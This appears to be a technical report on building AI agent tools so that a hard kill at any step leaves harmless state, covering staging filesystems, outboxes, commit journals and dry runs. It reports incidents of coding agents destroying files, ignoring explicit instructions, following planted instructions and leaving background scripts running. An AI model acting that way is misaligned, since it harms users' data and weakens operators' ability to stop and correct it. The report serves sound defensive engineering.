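# Designing AI agent tools so that a hard kill at any step does no harm

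## What a hard kill leaves behind, and what would make it harmless

An AI agent consists of a language model that chooses actions in a loop to pursue a task, and a program, called the harness, that runs the model. The harness gives the model the task and a list of tools, carries out each action the model chooses, and returns the result so the model can choose the next one. A tool call is one request to an outside function, such as writing a file or charging a card. The provider is whoever runs the service that receives the call, and the deployer is the person or organisation that puts the agent to work and chooses its tools and permissions. Many agents reach their tools through a shared interface, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that MCP's development kits had passed 400 million downloads a month by July 2026.

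An effect is a change that a tool call makes outside the agent, and it remains after the agent stops. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) describes the usual language-model agent as episodic, meaning that it takes a task, reasons, calls tools, returns an answer, then resets and loses whatever it learned. If somebody stops the agent in the middle of a task, its plan is lost, but anything providers have already acted on remains, such as a half-completed purchase. The tool designer's problem is to make sure that these leftover effects do no harm, wherever the stop falls and even if the agent never runs again.

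### Hard kills and polite stops

Unix-like systems can end a process with the signal SIGTERM or the signal SIGKILL. A program can block, handle or ignore SIGTERM, which GNU's documentation describes as the normal way to "politely ask a program to terminate". A well-behaved program responds to it by saving its state, deleting its temporary files and exiting. SIGKILL ends the process at once, before it can run another instruction, so the program has no chance to clean up. In this report, a hard kill is anything with that result, including a power cut or a machine crash.

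Tools should be designed to withstand hard kills, partly because many stops arrive without notice. Also, an operator who stops an agent because it is misbehaving has little reason to trust it with a last round of actions. A clean-up routine in the harness requires that trust, because it is more code that has to run correctly when something has already gone wrong, perhaps with the model still choosing what to do. Polite stops with a grace period are useful, but designing for them alone does not make a hard kill safe, whereas a tool that leaves things in order after a hard kill will also do so when the agent ignores or botches a polite stop.

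A hard kill stops only the process the operator targets. If the agent has started a script in the background, that script can keep running after the agent is killed, so it counts as one more effect the agent leaves behind.

### A trip, killed in the middle

Booking a trip has been a stock example of this problem for more than forty years. The database researcher Jim Gray used a travel agent's booking system to show where the theory of his day broke down (Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*), and Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, give much the same job to a language model. The version here has four steps. A small travel agency is the deployer, and its agent has to arrange a weekend away for one traveller. It has these tools:

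- `reserve_flight` buys a 400-euro seat on the agency's account with an airline.
- `book_hotel` takes a 300-euro room on the agency's account with a hotel.
- `charge_card` collects 700 euros from the traveller's card through a payment company.
- `send_email` tells the traveller that everything is in place.

These are ordinary tools with no safeguards. Each provider acts as soon as it gets the request, and nothing it does expires. Suppose the first two calls have gone through and the model has just chosen the third, the charge.

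If the kill happens before the payment request leaves the harness, the payment company never receives it and no money moves. The seat and the room stay reserved, because neither the airline nor the hotel can tell that the agent was killed.

A moment later the request is in flight, meaning the harness has sent it but has not yet received a response. Killing the agent now does not cancel the request, which is already on the network or in the payment company's queue. The company may well process it, so the traveller can lose 700 euros seconds after the agent has died. The request may also have been lost on the way, in which case nothing happens, and the operator cannot tell which of the two occurred.

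After a hard kill, the server may notice only the broken connection. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025), servers were not supposed to treat a disconnection as a cancellation, since connections drop for many reasons. A client that wanted to cancel was supposed to send an explicit message, which a dead client cannot do. The July 2026 revision reversed this rule for tools that the agent reaches over HTTP. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) rules, a server must treat a closed response stream as a cancellation of that request and should stop work on it "as soon as practical". This is an improvement for hard kills, because the closed stream now signals the cancellation. For tools that run on the agent's own machine and communicate through standard input and output, the Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) rules still call for an explicit message.

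Even over HTTP, cancellation may not stop a tool's work. It can arrive after the work is complete, and a server may ignore it if it cannot cancel the request. The rules do not require a server to undo what it has already done. With the Ruby development kit for the Model Context Protocol, a tool detects a cancellation only if its author has opted in and written code that checks for one. With the C# kit, a disconnection cancels the tool's work in one mode of operation, while in another, cancellation is tied to the lifetime of the whole session. The operating system normally closes a process's connections when the process dies, but it cannot do so after a power cut, so the server may take some time to detect the disconnection.

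*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) points out that a call such as booking a flight is a single step to the caller but a whole workflow to the provider, and the caller cannot see how deep that workflow goes. If a payment tool has already passed a charge on to a bank, stopping the tool leaves the bank's part running. Stopping the tool might even make things worse if it had moved the money and was about to write the receipt.

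If the kill comes slightly later, after the payment company has taken the 700 euros but before the harness has recorded the reply, the agency has at most a log entry showing that the agent attempted a charge. A request that got lost on the way would have left the same entry. Trofimov and Novikov build their whole analysis on this gap between what happened and what was recorded. An effect either occurred or did not, and "unknown" describes only the state of the software that made the call. Trouble starts when somebody acts on an unknown outcome as if it were known.

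Their worked example is an agent paying an invoice, but a clerk at the travel agency who finds the dead agent's log would be in the same position. If she charges the card again, the traveller may pay twice. If she assumes the charge went through and closes the file, the agency may never get its money. If she issues a refund, she may be refunding a payment that never took place. If she does nothing, the traveller may have paid for a trip that nobody has confirmed. She needs an authoritative answer from the payment company, which she can get only if the company built its service to provide one.

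Mohammadi and colleagues have some evidence of how much trouble this moment causes. They ran an agent on 30 retail customer-service tasks with unprotected tools and injected faults at a rate of one in ten tool calls. The agent finished 73% of the tasks cleanly when the fault was a silent duplicate delivery, but only 30% when the provider acted and the caller then got an error instead of the reply. The samples are small, and the harness stayed alive throughout, so the figures help show how hard it is to continue from this point but don't measure what a kill would have left behind.

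The remaining possibility is a kill between two calls. No request is outstanding, and the agent's log, if it survives, is complete and accurate. The state of the world can still be a bad one:

| Last call completed | What stands if the agent never runs again |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| `reserve_flight` | A seat, for which the agency owes 400 euros, and no room at the other end |
| `book_hotel` | A seat and a room; the agency owes 700 euros and has collected nothing |
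| `charge_card` | A complete trip, and a traveller who knows only that 700 euros have left the card |
| `send_email` | The finished job |

Every call in the table succeeded. Trofimov and Novikov give a sharper example of the same kind. An agent with a budget of 1,500 euros books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel to save time. Both bookings go through, for a total of 1,600 euros. Even without a hard kill, the agent cancels the hotel and is left with a flight that it cannot return. If a hard kill had stopped it just before the cancellation, both bookings would have stood.

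### What counts as harmless

A hard kill can be defined as harmless if, at every point where the agent could stop, the deployer has accepted beforehand the state that follows without further action by the agent. This definition allows the agent to leave traces, because forbidding them all would be too strict, and it is more precise than requiring the agent to leave no mess.

Let K be the set of points at which the agent can stop, R(k) the set of states that can follow a stop at point k if the agent does nothing more, and A the set of states the deployer has accepted. The condition is that R(k) ⊆ A for every k in K. R(k) is a set because a request in progress may or may not take effect, and the deployer has to accept both outcomes. If the trip's four calls are made one after another, there are five possible states, one for each row of the table. A kill during a call leaves the trip in one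 of two neighbouring rows, and the log may not show which. Parallel calls add more states. If the agent books the flight and hotel at the same time, a sixth state is possible, a room with no flight. If n calls are all in progress at once, any subset of them may take effect, which gives 2ⁿ possible states, or sixteen for four calls.

"No further act by the agent" excludes clean-up code in the harness and a restart that would finish the job. Other parties, such as the provider, a timer or a clerk, may still act. "The state that follows" includes effects that come after the kill, such as a request that arrives a second later or a hotel's bill to the agency a month later for a guest who never came.

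"Accepted beforehand" leaves the judgement to the deployer, who can make it without time pressure. The agency may accept some leftover notes in a scratch folder, or a reservation it can cancel for free. The definition is weak because the traveller and the hotel bear some of the consequences but have no say in the decision, so a careless deployer could accept nearly anything and call the result harmless. It does, however, produce a list that other people can read and dispute. The definition doesn't cover actions that were wrong from the start. A flight to the wrong city is a bad outcome with or without a kill, and Trofimov and Novikov also exclude such planning errors from their analysis.

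An unfinished state can become acceptable in three ways:

1. Nothing took effect. The agent had prepared the charge, say, but the payment company had no instruction to carry it out.
2. The effect ends by itself. The airline holds the seat until six o'clock and then puts it back on sale.
3. Someone else can and will put the effect right from a surviving record. A clerk sees that the agent has died, finds the booking numbers and cancels.

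The third is the hardest to meet, though it is the easiest to claim. "Can" means that a remedy exists and that the record holds enough to apply it, including which booking, what amount, and a way to find out whether the call went through. "Will" means that a particular person or running program is responsible for applying the remedy and is notified when it is needed. A refund button does not qualify if nobody has the job of pressing it. The record must also survive the kill, so it cannot be kept only in the memory of the killed process. Gray drew this lesson from Hansel and Gretel, calling their trail of crumbs the first undo and redo log and the bird that ate it the first log failure. He advised keeping the log on several storage devices that fail independently. For cases where no automatic remedy works, he suggested that the system might send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".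 That meets the present definition if the person reads the message and can act on it.

Most engineering for crashes aims instead to finish the job. In Gray's account, either a backup process takes over where the first one stopped, or the system undoes the unfinished work and a new process continues. The undoing matters for a hard kill because the database does it, and the database is still running. Gray saw a drawback in the systems of 1981, which tended to throw away all active work when they restarted. That was bearable with a hundred short jobs and people at terminals to resubmit them, but in his view "inconceivable" with ten thousand long ones. If an operator has killed an agent on purpose, throwing away its unfinished work is close to ideal. Restoring the agent from a saved checkpoint does little for the outside world. It brings back the agent's memory, as Mohammadi and colleagues note,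 but leaves the email and the booking as they were.

Whether an agent will let anyone stop it is a separate question. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), studied how to keep a learning agent from learning to avoid or seek interruption.

### Sorting effects by what anyone can do about them

The kind of effect determines which of the three ways is available, and a useful early classification comes from databases. A transaction is a group of actions that all take effect if it commits and have no effect if it aborts. Gray divided the actions inside a transaction into three kinds. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, need no undoing. Protected actions, such as changing a database record, can be undone, and the system must undo them if the transaction aborts. Real actions cannot be undone, and his examples involve cash dispensers and airplane wings.

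From this he concluded that real actions must wait for the commit. While the transaction is running, the system only writes them down. Once it has committed, the recovery system works through the list and performs each action. Every action has a name or number, so if the recovery system fails halfway and starts over, it can skip the ones already done. If somebody kills a cash withdrawal program before the commit, the machine has dispensed no cash. If the kill comes after the commit, the customer still gets the money, because the recovery system is now responsible for dispensing it.

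The trip fits this scheme badly, and Gray wrote that the transaction concept "crumbles" under the travel example. Each dealing with an airline or a hotel is a finished transaction with another organisation, and the travel agent cannot abort it afterwards on its own. Instead, the travel agent has to run a compensation, a new action that offsets the earlier one, such as a cancellation. Gray therefore added another kind, the nested transaction, which compensation can reverse but whose effects outsiders see before the whole trip is settled. He also wanted each nested transaction to return, as it ran, the name and details of its own compensation, for a log that users could read, which would help a clerk whose AI agent had been killed.

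Mohammadi and colleagues sort the effects of agent tools into three main classes, based on whether a later action can undo the effect and whether the software can hold it back.

- Reversible effects, such as file edits, database writes and refundable purchases, happen at once, and the software compensates for them if the task fails. Some carry a cost, like a hotel's cancellation fee.
- Bufferable effects, such as writes to local files, wait in a holding area until the commit.
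- Irreversible effects, such as emails, money transfers and physical actions, wait behind a gate and happen only on commit. In the meantime the agent gets a notice that its request is in the queue.

In principle, an effect can belong to more than one of these. For example, a tool might edit a file immediately and keep a copy of the old version, or it might delay the edit.

After a hard kill, the reversible class needs the most attention. Its effects happen immediately and have to be reversed if something goes wrong, but the label doesn't specify what will reverse them. A database can reverse its own changes because it outlives the agent. An airline seat has to be cancelled by the software around the agent. The Atomix prototype is a library inside a single process, so a kill that ends the process also ends the code that would have sent the cancellation, and the seat stays booked. The email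 is the least reversible part of the trip, but if something holds it until the end, a kill at any earlier point leaves no sent email to undo.

Set side by side, the two classifications sort the trip roughly as follows:

| Effect | Class in 1981 | Class in 2026 | What a hard kill leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working notes in a scratch file | Unprotected | Bufferable | At worst a file that nobody needs |
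| Uncommitted change to the agency's own database | Protected | Reversible | Nothing, once the database has discarded it |
| Seat, room and card charge | Nested transaction with a compensation | Reversible, sometimes at a cost | The effect, until somebody cancels or refunds |
| Confirmation email | Real | Irreversible | Nothing if a gate still held it; otherwise a message for good |

None of these classes is a fixed property of a tool. The same `reserve_flight` call may buy a refundable ticket or a non-refundable one, and a refundable ticket may stop being refundable at midnight. Trofimov and Novikov argue that no single scale from reversible to irreversible can capture what matters about a call, since deleting a record twice has the same effect as deleting it once, while adding one to a counter twice increases it by two. Other people may also act on a call's effects before the agent undoes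 them. In one of their examples, an agent sends an offer to a supplier and successfully withdraws it, but only after the supplier has acted on it. Similarly, refunding the card charge in the trip would return the 700 euros but could leave the customer with a rent payment that bounced while the money was missing.

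## Staging: keeping changes apart until someone commits them

Staging means that the agent makes its changes in a separate place. They take effect only when someone commits them, and an abort discards them. A person stages changes by hand when they edit a copy of a contract and replace the original only after a colleague has read the copy.

If the agent stages every change, a kill before the commit is harmless because the real state is untouched. R(k), the set of states that can follow a stop at point k, has a single member at every k before the commit. That member is the real state as it would have been without the agent, plus staged leftovers that have no effect. Staging four parallel calls can reduce the number of possible states after such a kill from sixteen to one. This holds only if the agent has no other way to change the real state, and the commit itself needs separate protection.

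### What agents do to files without staging

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports, mostly GitHub issues, of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. ("YOLO mode" means letting an agent act without asking for approval.) They left out cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. They counted 158 confirmed incidents, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that nobody had yet shown to cause harm.

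Among the incident and attack reports that made clear whether recovery was possible, 40% of cases were unrecoverable: 23% lost everything affected and 17% lost part of it. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, for example from backups. Users noticed at once in 83% of the cases where this was known, so many could have killed the agent immediately, but too late to save the files. These percentages come from cases people chose to report, so they don't show how often agents do damage.

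The causes overlap, with the model contributing to 168 of the 290 reports, the harness to 218 and the user to 105. In one case, a model tried to delete a file named "~" without escaping the character and deleted the user's home directory instead. The harness often failed because it checked the text of a command instead of its effect. A filter that blocks `rm` does not stop `find -delete` or a line of Python that removes the same file. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

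### How YoloFS stages file changes

Zhong and colleagues responded by moving control into the filesystem, which every command reaches however it is worded. Their system, YoloFS, sits between the agent and the computer's ordinary files, which they call the base filesystem. It consists of a Linux kernel module and a command-line program that runs each of the agent's commands in an environment where YoloFS is the root of the file tree. Shell scripts and compilers therefore go through YoloFS too. A background script that outlives its agent also stays in that environment, and its file writes remain staged.

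YoloFS keeps three structures:

- The file store holds the contents of every new or changed file. It is a flat directory in which each file has a number instead of its usual name.
- The override tree, in the kernel's memory, maps paths to contents. A path can lead to a numbered file in the store, to a location in the base filesystem, or to nothing if the agent has deleted it. Any path without an entry leads to the base file of the same name.
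- The session journal is a file on disk to which the kernel appends a record whenever the override tree changes.

When the agent opens an existing file for writing, YoloFS copies it into the store, and the agent edits the copy. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS marks the path as absent and leaves the base file alone. A rename changes only the map, so even a very large file needs no copying.

Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with a folder `a` that contains the files `x`, `y` and `z`. The agent performs six operations:

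| Operation | Journal record | What the agent then finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Empty `a/x` | `a/x` is now staged file 1 | `a/x` (empty), `a/y`, `a/z` |
| 2. Write new text to `a/x` | None | `a/x` (new text), `a/y`, `a/z` |
| 3. Delete `a/y` | `a/y` deleted | `a/x` (new text), `a/z` |
| 4. Rename `a/x` to `a/y` | `a/x` renamed to `a/y` | `a/y` (new text), `a/z` |
| 5. Create folder `c` | `c` is now staged file 2 | The same, plus an empty `c` |
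| 6. Move `a` to `c/b` | `a` renamed to `c/b` | `c/b/y` (new text), `c/b/z` |

After each step, the base filesystem still holds `a` with the original `x`, `y` and `z`. If an operator kills the agent after step 3, the deleted `y` is still in place for everyone else. Step 2 adds no record because it writes the text straight into staged file 1, so a kill partway through can leave a half-written file, but only in the store.

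To review the session, the user runs a command that replays the journal, rebuilds the override tree and compares it with the base. Here it would report that `a` has moved to `c/b`, `x` is gone and `y` has changed. The user can then commit, abort or leave the changes staged for later. Aborting clears the tree, the store and the journal. If the user commits, the command-line program goes through the tree path by path and makes the base match by putting staged files in place and moving or deleting base files.

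After a kill, the reviewer also needs to know whether the work was finished. By default, YoloFS adds a marker to the journal after each command, so records after the last marker indicate that a command was still running. The markers don't show whether the agent had completed its task. A reviewer who cannot tell should abort, because aborting restores a state the deployer has already accepted.

### Who may commit, and what survives a crash

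The agent cannot commit its own changes. When a process requests a commit, the kernel checks the process's root filesystem and rejects the request if the process is running inside the agent's environment. In 38 of the incident reports, the model ignored an explicit instruction, and in 21 it followed instructions that an attacker had planted in a file or web page. If such an agent could commit, staging would only delay the damage. The rule also helps with hard kills, because the commit runs in the user's own process and killing the agent cannot interrupt it.

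If the kill ends only the agent, the kernel keeps running and the staged view is unchanged. A power cut wipes the override tree from memory, but the journal and the staged files remain on disk. At the next start, the command-line program replays the journal to rebuild the tree and the kernel installs it, so the user has the same choice as before. A kill would be harmless even if the staged work were lost, but keeping it saves effort and preserves evidence of what the agent was doing.

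### What the tests measured

Zhong and colleagues ran two sets of tests. The first had 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made the damage easier to spot. After each command, YoloFS gave the agent a list of the files that had changed, and the agent could return to an earlier snapshot. The second set had 112 ordinary file operations, such as copying or searching, and measured how often the agent needed the user.

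The researchers ran Claude Code on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without YoloFS. They compared it with Codex on GPT-5.3-Codex, Copilot CLI on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini CLI on a preview of Gemini 3 Flash.

| Setup | 11 tasks with hidden damage | Success on 112 routine tasks | User interactions per routine task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | Agent reversed 8; the other 3 stayed staged | 99% | 0.4 |
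| Claude Code | Failed 10; asked the user in 1 | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | Asked the user in all 11 | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot CLI | Failed 10; asked the user in 1 | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | Failed 9; could not run the command in 2 | 75% | 2.2 |

In the three cases that Claude Code did not reverse, the damage looked like part of the job. One deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. The agent noticed the deletion but took it for normal behaviour. Staging kept the deletion from taking effect, but a reviewer would still have had to notice it and reject it to keep the files.

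None of these tests killed an agent, so they support staging only indirectly. In all 11 tasks, the damage stayed in the store and the base files remained intact. The same separation would protect the base files if the agent were killed before the commit. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may catch more of the damage themselves. That would change how often the agent needs a reviewer, but it wouldn't affect what remains after a kill.

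### Branches, forks and databases

Other systems stage by giving the agent a branch, a version of the files that can change without affecting the original. With copy-on-write, a branch is quick to create and takes little extra space, because it shares the original's data and copies a file only when something changes it. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, built a filesystem called BranchFS for agents that try several solutions in parallel. Each attempt gets its own branch, and once one commits, the others become invalid. Creating a branch took under 350 microseconds, even when the original held 10,000 files. They also propose a Linux system call, not yet implemented, that would end every process in a branch, including leftover background scripts, when the branch commits or aborts.

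Wang and Zheng's *Sandlock* (2026) is a sandbox, a confined environment for running untrusted code. By default, it intercepts a program's requests to the operating system to capture file writes. The deployer chooses whether to commit the captured writes, discard them or keep them for inspection. For hard kills, discarding or keeping them is better, because committing automatically at exit is safe only if the sandbox can distinguish a finished command from a killed one.

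Programmers can get much of this from git, the version-control system they already use. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant that gives each task its own git branch and working folder. The assistant stores each branch's details in git, so it can find pending work after a restart. If the project folder is not a git repository, however, it edits the user's real files. A deployer who relies on staging would want it to refuse. *Cordon* (2026) comes closer to that by either blocking an operation it cannot stage or recording that the agent has crossed the staging boundary. Git also does not track files outside the repository, and 42% of the incidents and attacks in the YoloFS study did harm beyond the project folder.

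Staging files is not always enough, because some tools hold most of their state in memory. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) forks a whole running sandbox, including its processes, memory, files and internal network connections. For one chip-design program, this cut the time to clone a session from 86.5 seconds to about one. An agent can work in the fork, and killing it there leaves the original session unchanged. The simplest way to commit is to carry on in the fork that worked and drop the others, which avoids merging. A fork cannot copy the outside world, so if a program in it sends a real payment request, the payment company will treat it like any other.

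A database transaction stages its changes until it commits. That suits short jobs, but an agent may work for hours, and a transaction that stays open that long can block other users or fill storage. Some databases therefore also offer branches, usually through copy-on-write. The agent changes rows in its branch, and a reviewer later applies those changes to the main database. This step can be harder than merging files. For example, two agents may each sell the last place on a tour in their own branches, and both sales look valid until someone tries to combine them.

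### Holding messages in an outbox

None of this helps with the email or the charge in the trip example. *Sandlock* does not capture network effects, but it suggests a future extension that would hold outgoing web requests until the commit.

An outbox stages messages. The agent's `send_email` tool adds the message to a list and returns, and a separate program sends it. *L3M* (2026) enforces this division through permissions. An agent may place letters only in its own outbox, and a postmaster delivers them. The user's settings determine which other machines the mail can reach.

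A kill can still do harm when writing and sending are separate, because a program that sends everything in the outbox will also send messages left by a killed agent. Suppose the travel agent puts "your trip is booked" in the outbox and the operator kills it before it charges the card. If the email goes out, the traveller will think the trip is booked when nobody has paid for it. The message has to wait for the commit, as Gray's real actions do. A clerk at the travel agency could approve the commit after checking the payment. If the clerk finds that the agent was killed before it charged the card, they only need to delete the draft.

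If the agency keeps its bookings in a database, the outbox can be a table in that database. The program that commits a booking writes the booking and the message in one transaction, so a kill leaves both or neither. The sender then reads the table, sends each message and marks it as sent. A kill between sending and marking can still cause a duplicate, because the restarted sender finds the message unmarked. Preventing that requires idempotent calls, which have the same effect whether the sender makes them once or twice.

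### A kill during the commit

In the six-operation example, a commit must make at least four changes to the base filesystem: create `c`, move `a` to `c/b`, delete `x` and replace `y`. Suppose the program makes them in that order and a power cut stops it after the second. The folder is now at `c/b`, but it still holds the old `x`, `y` and `z`. The user never approved this intermediate state, and a script that depends on `a` will fail. In general, m changes made in a fixed order have m − 1 intermediate states, and the deployer is unlikely to have accepted them all.

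BranchFS appears to have the same weakness. According to Wang and Zheng, a commit applies the branch's deletions to the parent, copies the changed files into it, and then raises a counter that invalidates the other branches. A kill after the first step would leave the parent with files missing and none of the new content. Wang and Zheng call the commit atomic, meaning that it happens completely or not at all, but they report no crash test.

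One remedy is to build the complete new version beside the old one and then switch a single pointer to it. On Unix-like systems the pointer can be a small file or link, because renaming one file over another replaces the name in a single step. A kill leaves the old version in use unless the switch has already happened, in which case the new one is in use. This works well for a website or a single project folder. It is much harder when an agent has edited files all over a disk, since every program that reads them would have to go through the same pointer.

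The other remedy is a commit journal, which applies Gray's list of postponed actions to files. The committing program first saves the full list of changes to disk, then applies them in a way that is safe to repeat, and finally clears the list. If the program is killed partway through, a separate recovery process finishes the work. This works even if the agent never runs again, because the user has already approved the changes and the recovery process only carries them out. Someone has to make sure that the recovery process runs, and other programs should not read the files until it has finished.

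*Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment* (Shi, 2026) tested this approach with real kills. Its system, Codetrip, maintains an index that coding agents use to look up functions and see what calls them. The index is spread over several stores, so a careless update could pair new source code with an old call graph. Codetrip first saves the whole update in a journal, then updates the source and symbol stores and some bookkeeping data. Next it updates the call graph and advances the official version number in one atomic step, then clears the journal. After a crash, it finishes any pending update before it answers queries.

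Shi stopped the process with SIGKILL at five points in this sequence, 30 times each on two code repositories. All 300 trials recovered the complete new version, and the median time from restart to a correct answer was between 77 and 131 milliseconds. One further attempt did not count because the test machine ran out of disk space. The test also shows why an atomic switch may need a journal beside it, since a kill can happen after some stores have changed but before the switch, or after the switch but before the clean-up. This is good evidence for the design, but it concerns an index rather than an agent's file changes. Shi built both the system and the test, and did not simulate power loss or half-completed disk writes.

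YoloFS uses neither remedy for its commit. YoloFS's *Design and implementation* describes an atomic swap of the override tree, but this happens when the agent returns to an earlier snapshot, and it affects only the staged view. The session journal survives a crash, but it lists the agent's changes, not how far a commit has got. Running the commit again could fail because the program would try to move `a`, which would no longer be there. Zhong and colleagues describe no procedure for finishing a half-applied commit.

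This gap matters for a power cut, a system crash or a kill of the user's own command-line program, but not for a kill aimed at the agent, whose process takes no part in the commit. The exposure is short. In a test based on work on the Linux kernel, committing more than 100,000 files took an extra 3.5 seconds. A deployer who cannot accept even that risk could take a backup just before each commit, or record the commit's progress and make every step safe to repeat.

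### What staging costs

While the agent works on its staged copy, other people may change the real files. BranchFS avoids conflicts by making the original read-only as long as branches exist, so everyone else has to wait. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) lets the original change and merges at the end. It compares the version of each file that the agent started from with the current version and the agent's version. If the two sets of edits touch different lines, it combines them. If they change the same lines in incompatible ways, it refuses the whole commit before touching any real file. This rule protects against conflicting edits but does not address a kill while the program is writing the merged files.

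A merge can also succeed and still be wrong. One agent might rename a function while another adds a call to the old name forty lines below. The edits merge because they do not overlap, but the program no longer works. Aegis OS can run a check before committing, such as compiling the code, and in Zhao's tests this caught all ten conflicts of this kind. After a kill, nobody may be left to explain the agent's half of a conflict, and the longer the staged work waits, the more conflicts it will probably have. Aborting is then often less work than repairing the merge.

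Reviewing also takes time. Aegis OS lets a user approve each commit or give a standing approval for an hour. In 50 scripted tasks with 1,500 tool calls, approving each commit took 50 prompts, and standing approval took one. Under standing approval, however, an agent can commit unfinished work without anyone reading it, and a kill can then fall between two such commits, so the deployer has to be willing to accept the state after each one.

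Staging is least useful when the agent needs an answer from outside. A question to the hotel about late arrival gets no reply while it sits in the outbox. A staged flight booking reserves no seat, so the price may rise or the flight may sell out before anyone commits. The agent could plan around a placeholder, but it cannot know that the plan will work. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest committing after each phase of a task instead of after the whole workflow. Answers can then arrive between phases, but if the agent is killed after the agency commits the flight and before the hotel phase, the customer again has a flight and no hotel room.

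Reads cannot be staged. Once an agent has read a password and sent it somewhere, discarding its file changes does not make the password secret again. Leaks of this kind made up 17% of the incidents and attacks in the YoloFS study. YoloFS therefore applies its access rules before each read. For paths the user has marked as sensitive, it pauses the command and asks for permission, then denies the request if nobody answers in time.

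## Dry runs and previews: seeing the effect before causing it

A dry run is a call that reports what an action would do without doing it. Google's *Welcome to the AIP Newsletter* (2020) gives the example of a request for new servers, where the user may first want to see how much it would add to the size and cost of the whole fleet. Unlike staging, which produces changes that someone can commit later, a dry run produces only a report, so the agent still has to carry out the action.

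Dry runs can therefore help where staging is weakest. The travel agency cannot stage a seat on an airline's plane, but if the airline offers dry runs, the agency could check the price and whether the ticket is refundable.

### How much a dry run checks

Providers use the name "dry run" for checks of very different depth, and some check only permissions. AWS's *RunInstances* documents a `DryRun` option for the call that starts virtual machines on EC2, Amazon's cloud computing service. The option checks whether the caller has the required permissions and returns an error either way, `DryRunOperation` if the caller has them and `UnauthorizedOperation` if not. A harness that treats every error as a failure would misread `DryRunOperation`, so an agent tool that wraps this call should report it as a passed permission check.

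Other dry runs check whether the request is valid. Under Google's AIP-163 convention, callers can set a `validate_only` field to have the service check a request without acting on it. Google also has a program that checks interface definitions against its design rules, and it flags calls that change certain kinds of resource but lack this field, according to Google's *Required change validation*. AWS has a comparable option for its network firewall, which checks permissions and parameters and returns the value that the real request would return, according to AWS's *dryRun*. A valid request can still fail. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) gives the example of a server template that passes the syntax check but fails when deployed because it names an outdated machine image.

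The most thorough dry runs compute the whole change. Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, sends every change through a central server. Its *KEP-576* (2018) proposes that the server process a dry-run request almost as it would a real one. The server fills in default values, checks the request, merges it with what already exists and passes it to plug-ins called admission controllers, which can alter or reject it. It then returns the resulting object without saving it. The server leaves a few values blank, such as the object's random identifier, because a real run would generate different ones.

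This works for one request at a time. If an agent dry-runs creating an object and then updating it, the second dry run fails because the object doesn't exist yet. Terraform, a tool that builds servers and networks from a written description, avoids this problem by planning all the changes together. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the command reads the current state of the existing objects, compares it with the description and lists the actions needed to make them match. The user can save this plan to a file, review it and apply it later.

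Some dry runs never contact the provider. The guide *dry run* describes a command-line tool for Google's office services whose `--dry-run` option checks the form of a request on the user's computer. A dry run of a file deletion shows the file's ID, but it doesn't check that the file exists or that the user may delete it. The guide still advises AI agents to run every request this way first and to execute it if the check passes. Kubernetes' command-line program can mislead users in a similar way, because `--dry-run=client` only prints what it would send. The full check happens on the server and requires `--dry-run=server`.

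If the airline in the trip example offered a dry run of `reserve_flight`, the agency might learn the following:

| Depth | What the dry run reports | What the agency still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the request | The request has all the required fields | Whether the airline would accept it |
| Permission | The agency's account may buy seats | Whether this flight exists |
| Validity | The flight, date and passenger details are acceptable | What exactly the airline would do |
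| Full change | One seat, 400 euros, non-refundable | Whether this will still be true in a minute |

Coverage is also patchy. AWS did not add a dry run to Kinesis, its data streaming service, until 1 September 2026, according to Classmethod's *I Tried Out "DryRun," the New Feature Now Supported by Kinesis* (2026). An agent with twenty tools will probably have dry runs for only some of them, and those will vary in how much they check.

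### What a rehearsal is worth under a hard kill

If an operator kills the agent during a true dry run, the state stays as it was before the run. Once the agent starts the real calls, a kill can do just as much harm as it could have without the dry run. Even after a perfect preview of the trip's four calls, a kill can still leave the trip in any of the five states from the first table. The preview's benefit is indirect and depends on how the deployer uses it.

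After a dry run, the deployer can refuse the real one. In Trofimov and Novikov's example of the agent that overspent by booking a flight and a hotel in parallel, dry runs would have shown both prices before the agent booked either. The harness could then have compared the total with the budget and blocked the calls. A preview also gives human reviewers more information than the text of a command, which they often approve without being able to see what the command will do.

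The deployer can also split the run into smaller parts. AWS recommends starting 500 machines with five requests for 100 each instead of one request for all 500. It gives speed as the reason, but the split also means that a request in flight during a kill can start at most 100 machines. However, a kill between requests can now leave 100, 200, 300 or 400 machines running and incurring charges. Splitting helps only if the deployer can accept each of these new stopping points.

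Finally, the deployer can change the order of the calls. If an agent makes n calls in sequence, a kill can leave any of n − 1 unfinished states, and the effect of call i is present in n − i of them. Suppose the agent makes four calls, and dry runs show that the flight is non-refundable and the hotel room is free to cancel. Moving the flight from first to second, after the room, reduces the number of unfinished states that include it from three to two. A kill after the first call then leaves only a room booking, which a clerk can cancel for free.

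A saved plan needs care because it remains after the agent is killed. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, Terraform applies a saved plan without asking for confirmation, since it treats passing the file as approval. As with an outbox, a pipeline that processes everything it finds will also process what a killed agent left behind, so it should require a separate approval that the agent cannot give. Plan files can also contain passwords in readable form, so someone should delete any that won't be used.

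### When the state changes after the preview

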